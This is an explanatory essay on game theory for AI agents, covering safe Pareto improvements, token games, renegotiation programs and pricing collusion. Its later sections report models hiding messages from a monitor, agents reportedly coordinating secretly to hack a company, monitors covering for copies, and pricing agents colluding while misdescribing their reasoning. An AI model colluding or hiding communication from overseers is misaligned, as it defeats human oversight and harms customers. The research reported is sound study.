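In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's games, an outcome worth 6 to player 1 and 2 to player 2 is already efficient, so an improvement has to keep its payoffs unchanged. Player 2 also has some payoffs above 2 and some below. Stretching or shrinking these around 2 would lower some of them, so all of player 2's payoffs have to stay the same and only player 1 can gain. Another outcome is worth 4 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. Any way of giving player 1 more than 4 there also gives player 2 more than 0, so the solution is to carry out an outcome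 worth 5 to each and have player 2 burn its 5. Player 2 still ends up with 0, and player 1 gets 5 instead of 4. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if no ordinary token game works for two players, burning can help at most one of them.

Token games can achieve much more if the players can pay each other. Any improved outcome then becomes achievable if its payoffs add up to no more than the highest total in the real game. Suppose that in ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, driver 1 gets 6 instead of 5 when it dares and driver 2 swerves. Token games without payments can't help here because the game has no dominated actions to use. A token game with payments can change each of driver 1's payoffs *v* to 0.8*v* + 1.2, which raises every payoff below 6, and leave driver 2's payoffs as they are. But driver 2 gains nothing from this, so it has no particular reason to agree.

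Payments alone fail in the symmetric version of Chicken, where the drivers' payoffs add up to 6 in every outcome except the crash. The drivers can still gain by bringing in a third party, whom Sauerberg and Oesterheld call an outside bettor.

1. The drivers create a security, a contract that pays its holder 24 points if both slips read "Dare" and nothing otherwise.
2. They sell it before they play and split the price.
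3. They write their slips as usual. Whatever the slips say, both drivers swerve on the road, which gives each of them 3.
4. They then make payments that leave each driver with the payoff its slip would have led to in the original game. If both wrote "Dare", each has to end up with −9, so each pays 12 to the holder of the security.

A bettor who expects each driver to write "Dare" with probability 1/6 values the security at 24/36, or 2/3 of a point. The drivers' expected total in that equilibrium is 16/3. If the bettor pays the full value, the total rises to 6, the game's maximum. Selling the security is the reverse of buying insurance, because the drivers receive a fixed sum now and pay out when things go badly.

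The drivers gain from any price above zero, so only the bettor, who is taking an ordinary gamble, has to estimate the chance of a clash. The bettor profits when both drivers dare, and so has a motive to set them against each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld rule this out by assuming that the bettor has no other contact with the drivers. They also assume that the drivers make no other commitments before the sale, and that the price stays secret until the drivers have played, so that it can't influence their choices. Two separate groups of players could swap their securities instead of selling them to a bettor.

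### How often the methods work

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested all of these methods except the outside bettor on random two-player games. They generated 50,000 games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, or 350,000 in total, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared the methods with a simple agreement on one fixed outcome that is at least as good for both players as anything that could happen by default.

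| Method | Some SPI exists | Both players can gain | The players' favourite SPIs conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| One fixed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| Delegation | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| Delegation, with duplicate actions | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| Delegation, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 7.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game, with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
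| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 8.3% |

Token games with payments work in nearly half of the games, far more often than any other method. But about 71% of these successes help only one player. They let both players gain in only 13.3% of the games, which is hardly better than delegation with payments.

All the methods do better if players also rule out any action that is worse than some random mixture of their other actions. Token games with payments then work in 51.6% of games, and those with burning in 16.4%. This requires a stronger assumption about how well the players reason.

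These percentages are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often a real dispute would allow an SPI, because the payoffs in real disputes aren't random. Many real disputes resemble Chicken, and the people involved may know of drastic or generous options that a random payoff table lacks.

### Do agents really play similar games alike?

Everything so far assumes like play, which is open to doubt. Thomas Schelling's work on *focal points* pointed out that people often coordinate by using names and context, which a table of payoffs leaves out. For instance, two drivers might both know that the one coming uphill usually has priority, but this custom might not carry over to slips of paper. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any relevant context should count as part of the game, so the assumption would either not apply or would require the players to carry the context over too.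 This protects the theory but narrows its use, since most real disputes have a history.

Language models may not meet the assumption either. In experiments by Kundu and colleagues, rewording a similarity score could stop a model from cooperating. An agent this sensitive to wording could well write "Dare" in a token game but swerve when the same game is set on a road. Researchers could test this by giving models pairs of games with the same structure but different stories.

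The assumption about dominated actions can also fail if the representatives can make further commitments of their own or will meet again. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, players may have good reason to choose the dominated action.

### Agreeing on an improvement

A game often has several SPIs, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Chicken with the option to concede shows how this happens. Its highest total is 8, while every outcome of ordinary Chicken except the crash totals 6, so the drivers have 2 points to share out. Each of the following token games is safe for both:

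| Change to the payoffs | Driver 1 dares, driver 2 swerves | Driver 1 swerves, driver 2 dares | Both swerve | Both dare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*v* + 2.5 for each driver | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | −2, −2 |
| *v* + 1 for each driver | 6, 2 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 | −8, −8 |
| *v* + 2 for driver 1 only | 7, 1 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | −7, −9 |

A driver who is sure of winning prefers adding 1 to every payoff, while one who fears a crash prefers halving the payoffs and adding 2.5. Driver 1 would most like the last version, and driver 2 would most like its mirror image. If they can't agree, they play the original game, with its risk of a real crash.

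Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how severe such conflicts are in their random games, assuming that every possible outcome of the original game was equally likely. When two players wanted different token games with payments, a player that accepted the other's favourite got on average only 9% of the gain it would have got from its own. The figure was 46% for delegation without payments, rising to 75% when duplicate actions were allowed. A standard compromise from bargaining theory, which maximises the product of the two gains, gave each player 62% of its best gain with token games and payments, and 82% with plain delegation. Payments increase the gains available, but also the conflict over how to divide them. Real negotiations would probably be harder, since the players in these calculations knew how much each improvement was worth to the other.

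### Would a rational player accept?

An SPI is better than the default, but a player may have an even better option. DiGiovanni credits Oesterheld with pointing out this gap in the justification for SPIs. For example, the two countries' new instructions are better than telling the commissions to play the original game, but once war does no harm, a parliament might prefer to appoint a tougher commission. If the other parliament foresees this, it may refuse to take part.

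*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies when players would choose to take part. Unlike the parliaments, its players have definite beliefs about each other, which may be wrong, and maximise their expected payoffs. In the main example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting for their owners, which takes place only if both assistants name the same one of three time slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to owner 1 and 1 to owner 2, Slot 2 is worth 1 to owner 1 and 3 to owner 2, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. A missed meeting is worth 0 to both.

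Each owner may think the other's assistant will probably give way, and so submit a program that always insists on its owner's favourite slot. If both do this, the meeting doesn't happen, even though each program can read the other.

A *renegotiation program* adds a second stage to such a default. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the renegotiation program follows its own default. If the other program does, it computes the outcome that the two defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. For example, both programs might propose Slot 3 to replace a missed meeting.

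An owner has little to lose by adding this stage. If the other program doesn't renegotiate or proposes something different, the result is the same as before. If the proposals match, both owners do at least as well. This holds only if nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since a program that never renegotiates has no obvious reason to treat a renegotiator differently.

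The proposals still have to match, so the problem of choosing between improvements returns. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The owners have no reason to disagree about the rule, because they can adjust their sets to get the same result under any other rule.

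They prove that under similar assumptions about punishment, players are willing to use sets that guarantee each player its lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. This payoff is 1 for each owner in the meeting example. It is also 1 in Chicken, where a driver gets it by swerving while the other dares. A player therefore does no worse than if it had given in completely.

The idea is to offer the other player no more than it could get by giving in. If driver 1 were willing to replace a crash with an outcome worth 3 to each, driver 2 would have much less reason to swerve. Offering driver 2 an outcome worth only 1 seems safe, because driver 2 could get that by swerving.

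The guarantee is modest, because the drivers could reach 1 each by crashing one time in six and both swerving otherwise. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players sometimes do no better than this minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

DiGiovanni has since acknowledged that the construction is flawed because it makes the fallback offer unconditionally. In Chicken, if a crash always turns into 1 point each, daring earns a driver 5 rather than 3 when the other swerves, and either choice earns 1 when the other dares. Daring is now never worse and sometimes better, so both drivers dare and get 1 each, less than the 8/3 they would have averaged in the random equilibrium without renegotiation. The improvement is safe for any fixed pair of defaults, but it can tempt players to choose more aggressive ones.

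The likely fix is to make the offer only to a player that bargains no harder because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but has not confirmed it formally. The fix would require programs to verify how another program would have behaved in other circumstances, which is far easier with a short program than with a neural network. Researchers also disagree about what "no harder" should mean. For example, an agent might demand 60% of a resource whether or not its partner takes part in the SPI, but might have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the partner would stay out.

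Timing may matter too. The existing proofs assume that players commit simultaneously. Suppose instead that two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both could lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. Promising to back down in that case might not help, because each may fear that the other would exploit the promise.

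DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default but worries that earlier systems or their developers could accidentally rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but it would also prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could not reach any human. DiGiovanni's organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk, plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs. So far, its researchers have found that models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even with substantial background material in the prompt.

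## Is game theory the right foundation, and is cooperation always wanted?

Models that reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements may only need better training, but some critics suspect that game theory itself is a poor fit for agents built on language models. It gives each player a set of strategies and a fixed payoff for every outcome, and these agents may have no such payoffs. Another worry is that if the theory does help agents cooperate with each other, they could do so at the expense of everyone else.

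### Do language models have payoffs?

Conitzer and Oesterheld expect game theory to become more useful as AI advances, because agents will interact in more sophisticated ways. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, compare an AI agent to the utility maximiser of economic theory, since it is an algorithm that optimises an implicit objective, which designers can even program or train. But they add that AI agents' responses to incentives are less clear than human workers' and depend on training.

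There is also a practical argument for assuming self-interest. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss giving agents cooperative dispositions, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They warn that remedies that require changing agents' objectives are unlikely to help when rival companies build the agents independently. Contracts can work between agents without goodwill, as long as the agents prefer more points to fewer. The success of contracts in *CoopEval* supports this, though the researchers had told the models to maximise their points, and most users never state their goals so exactly.

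*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) explains human behaviour without assuming built-in payoffs. It treats people as if they had a language model in their heads. In this theory, people act by completing a pattern, in effect by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this. Their tastes come from culture and experience, and other people maintain norms with sanctions ranging from frowns to prison. On this view, calculating one's advantage is itself a norm that applies only in some settings.

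Leibo and colleagues object that game theorists have to supply the payoffs from outside the theory, and that small changes in the payoffs' order can transform the result. In the running game, if mutual cooperation were worth 5 to each player instead of 3, it would be an equilibrium, and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Some experiments fit the norm-based view well. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, where cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, where they pull over to the left. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The drivers shared a goal, so the failures came from the conventions they had learned. Hammond and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, in which several generations of agents played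 the same repeated dilemma and could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated 80–90% of the time, while Gemini agents often fell below 60%. The models are old, but the results show that agents facing the same payoffs can behave differently.

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives matter. They claim that their theory explains the same facts more simply, and they apply it mainly to dealings between strangers. It is less clear how a designer would use the theory to predict the effect of a new rule. In the running game, game theory predicts that a contract works if the penalty for defecting is above 1 point. A norm theorist would need to know which pattern the agents will complete before making a prediction. Norms seem most useful for predicting which of several equilibria agents will reach, a question game theory doesn't answer.

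The two approaches can also work together. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes agents that share a renewable resource without knowing exactly how their actions lead to rewards. The agents propose norms in ordinary language, vote on them, and copy agents that do well. Payoffs still matter because they determine whom the agents copy.

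### Training for a world that reacts

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use game theory to criticise how developers train AI. They call the usual method solipsistic because it treats the world as a fixed source of data that doesn't react to the system. In their opening example, three rival reservation agents learn to make phantom bookings for their users. The restaurants' agents respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Every agent has done its job, but hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty.

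Trivedi and colleagues separate the direct effect of a strategy from the effect of other people's reactions to it. Suppose each phantom booking gains an agent 2 points if restaurants behave as they did in the past, but their reaction takes away 3 points. The agent's training data would show a gain of 2 points, while its owner would lose 1. The researchers call this kind of optimisation self-undermining. They prove that it occurs if the reactions harm the agent and are strong enough, but they report no experiments and don't show how often reactions are that strong.

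Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a sufficiently capable agent could predict the reactions, because widespread deployment creates situations that no past data cover, and people change their behaviour when they know someone is predicting it. They also argue that an agent modelling a rival that is modelling it has to cut the regress short. Programs can sometimes solve this last problem, as FairBots do, but only if they are short and can read each other's code. Trivedi and colleagues add that even a correct prediction would not make it legitimate to impose an outcome on people who have no chance to contest it.

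They also reject the idea that competition will eliminate uncooperative agents by itself. Selection favours cooperation when partners are identifiable and meet again, but a company can retrain an agent or deploy it under another name. The *CoopEval* simulations are consistent with this, since selection spread cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts but not without them.

Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test agents against counterparts that adapt, and to design institutions along with the agents, which is close to what cooperative AI researchers already do. Their more serious challenge to game theory is that AI systems can change what people want, as recommendation algorithms may do. A table of fixed payoffs can't describe an agent that serves its user's preferences while also shaping them.

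### What counts as one player?

Thousands of instances of a model may share the same weights but have different users and prompts. A modeller can describe them in several ways, and each description leads to a different part of the theory.

| Who the players are | When the description fits | Theory that applies |
|---|---|---|
| The users, who choose agents to act for them | Each instance is loyal to its user | Program games and delegation |
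| The individual instances | Each instance makes its own choices | Ordinary games, with correlated choices if the instances are similar |
| All the instances together | They share one goal | A single player with imperfect recall |

Kundu and colleagues point out that two instances with the same weights are exact copies only if they also share the same prompt, surrounding software and quantisation (the numerical precision at which the model runs). Two customers' agents will rarely share all of these.

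The instances' own view can also affect what they do. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put three models in a simulated world where each instance pays 10 credits per round to keep running and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. Each model chose between packages that set the work and pay for itself and another instance. In the basic version, the other instance never learned of the choice.

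GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other instance's credits as highly as its own when the prompt called that instance its "continuation" or its "fork". It was also often willing to shut down so that a continuation could have 10,000 extra credits, but almost never for a fork. The prompts differed only in that word, and described the other instance as a duplicate of everything in the model's context so far.

Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every instance and would shut down to keep another running. The main exception was an instance that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable's choices hardly changed when it learned that they would be public, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that when it cooperated, it was mostly not doing so to gain a later advantage. Sol and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 gave more when their choices were public, which suggests that reputation was part of their motive.

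Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can greatly change how current models behave, so these results may not carry over to other settings. In the basic version, 19% of GLM's sampled answers also mentioned that the situation might be a test or otherwise artificial. But the difference between a fork and a continuation is still a problem for the theory, because it means a modeller can't work out a model's payoffs from the credits alone.

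Suppose each player in the running game values a point for the other player at *w* points of its own. A player that cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the other player 3, so it cooperates if 3*w* ≥ 1, or *w* ≥ 1/3. The threshold for the similarity *b* is also 1/3, because there too an agent gives up 1 point for a chance at 3. Someone who sees two copies cooperate therefore can't tell whether they care about each other or treat their own choices as evidence of what the other will do. Perrault and Wilder's one-sided choices help separate the two motives, because the other instance has no matching decision to make. At Sol's *w* of 1 for a continuation, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the better choice whatever the other player does.

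Repeated games raise a similar question, since they assume that today's player cares what happens to tomorrow's. Suppose a new instance of the agent plays each round and values a later instance's points at *w* times its own. Defecting gains the current instance 1 point but loses each later instance 2 points. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, there are four later rounds on average, so cooperating is worthwhile if 8*w* ≥ 1, or *w* ≥ 1/8. An instance therefore needs to care only slightly about its successors to cooperate, though it will defect if it doesn't care at all.

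Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that designers could deliberately draw the boundaries between agents to bring about cooperation. This could hurt users, because an agent that counts every copy as part of itself may cooperate well with a copy that represents someone else but bargain less hard for its own user.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than 40 researchers that includes Conitzer, Oesterheld and Leibo, divide failures between agents into three kinds.

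| Failure | The agents' goals | Do we want them to cooperate? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two driving models pull over to different sides |
| Conflict | Partly opposed | Yes | Agents sharing a fishery or pasture use it up |
| Collusion | Usually partly opposed | No | Pricing algorithms keep prices high |

They expect more capable agents to solve many miscoordination problems, but warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because in those cases the agents' own goals work against the outcome we want.

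The running game can also describe price collusion. Cooperating then means keeping prices high, and defecting means undercutting the other seller. Each seller gets 3 points if both keep prices high and 1 if both undercut. The extra points come from customers paying higher prices, but customers aren't players, so their losses don't appear in the table.

When sellers collude, the same devices work against their customers. With grim trigger, each seller threatens a permanent price war if the other cuts its price. A mediator could be a pricing service that both sellers use, and readable code would let each seller's program check that the other will keep its price high. Even a safe Pareto improvement can hurt customers, since it protects only the players. If two sellers replaced a price war with something harmless to both of them, they would be better off, but their customers would lose the low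 prices.

### What pricing algorithms do

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea of algorithmic collusion to around 2015. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, a study by Assad and others found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with some competition. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to collude. The study is good evidence of harm to drivers, but stations chose whether to adopt the software, which makes its effect harder to isolate.

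In simulations, simple value-based learners also learn to keep prices high, and Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that such learners can come to collude in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This is consistent with the earlier result that value-based learners end up defecting against copies of themselves, because that result concerned single rounds. In a repeated game, a learner can discover that undercutting today can lead to lower rewards tomorrow.

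Language models behave similarly. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Trivedi and colleagues report that pricing agents studied by Fish and colleagues reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. They also report that in another study, agents selling several goods divided the markets between them.

Reading the agents' reasoning is not enough to prevent collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported its intent to cooperate but misrepresented how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched how it set prices still kept them above the competitive equilibrium. A regulator may therefore find nothing to object to in an honest account of each step. Hammond and colleagues also note that existing law may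 not cover algorithms that collude without clear intent.

### Agents that work together against their overseers

Several methods for making AI safe depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other. For example, one system may check another's work, or two may argue opposite sides before a human judge. If a monitor is checking a copy of itself, the reasons for cooperating with a copy could also lead it to hide that system's misbehavior.

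Agents that cooperate in secret also need a way to communicate. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and others in which one model hid a message in innocent-looking text for another to decode, while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18% of the time, while the much older GPT-2 couldn't do it at all. Success rates rose when the two models shared information that the monitor lacked. Because the models were assigned this task, the experiment shows that they can communicate secretly, but not whether they tend to conspire.

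The OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company are a more worrying case, because nobody had asked them to. Perrault and Wilder point out that the public evidence doesn't reveal their motive. The agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or they may have found it easy to work with near-duplicates that had the same goal. Giving agents opposing rewards should stop them from cooperating if they do so because they share a goal, but not if they value the group's success for its own sake.

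### Failing together

Similar agents can do harm without cooperating. Trivedi and colleagues describe automated devices on an electricity grid that respond to the same price signal. They all switch on when power is cheap and off when the price rises, which can destabilise the grid they were meant to steady. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on the same few models and so to share biases and security holes. They cite an experiment in which a single malicious image could spread from agent to agent through a simulated network of up to a million agents. Using models from different companies may help less than hoped, since Kundu and colleagues cite studies that found similar errors and weaknesses across companies' models.

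Suppose three agents check a document, and each misses a given error 10% of the time. If they err independently, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If they are exact copies that always err together, all three miss it 10% of the time. If they behave like copies in 80% of cases and independently in the rest, all three still miss it about 8% of the time.

Hammond and colleagues suggest using more varied agents and underlying models. But this would weaken cooperation based on similarity, which needs *b* to be at least 1/3 in the running game. Contracts and mediators don't need similar agents, so a designer who fears shared failures has a good reason to prefer them.

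### Using the theory to prevent cooperation

In response to the worry about collusion, Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that many of the same questions are useful to people who want to prevent cooperation. Researchers who know which conditions lead learning systems to cooperate can identify what to remove to prevent it.

For example, the earlier result on slow punishment shows that if a seller can undercut for *d* rounds before its rival reacts, high prices last only if γ^*d* is at least 1/3, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.7, high prices survive a three-round delay (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) but not a four-round delay (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). A regulator could therefore try to slow the flow of price information between sellers, although it is hard to hide prices from rivals while showing them to customers. Hammond and colleagues also cite work in which coarser price steps made collusion harder, but they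 describe research on prevention as scarce and mostly limited to simple economic settings.

*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises Idowu and colleagues' list of remedies already used against cartels, including fines, audits and leniency for whistleblowers. Applying them to AI raises the question of identity again, because an agent that has been caught may come back as a new one. Regulators also have to tell harmful collusion from useful cooperation. The players' payoffs aren't enough for this because they leave out customers' losses, which regulators would have to add to the payoff table.
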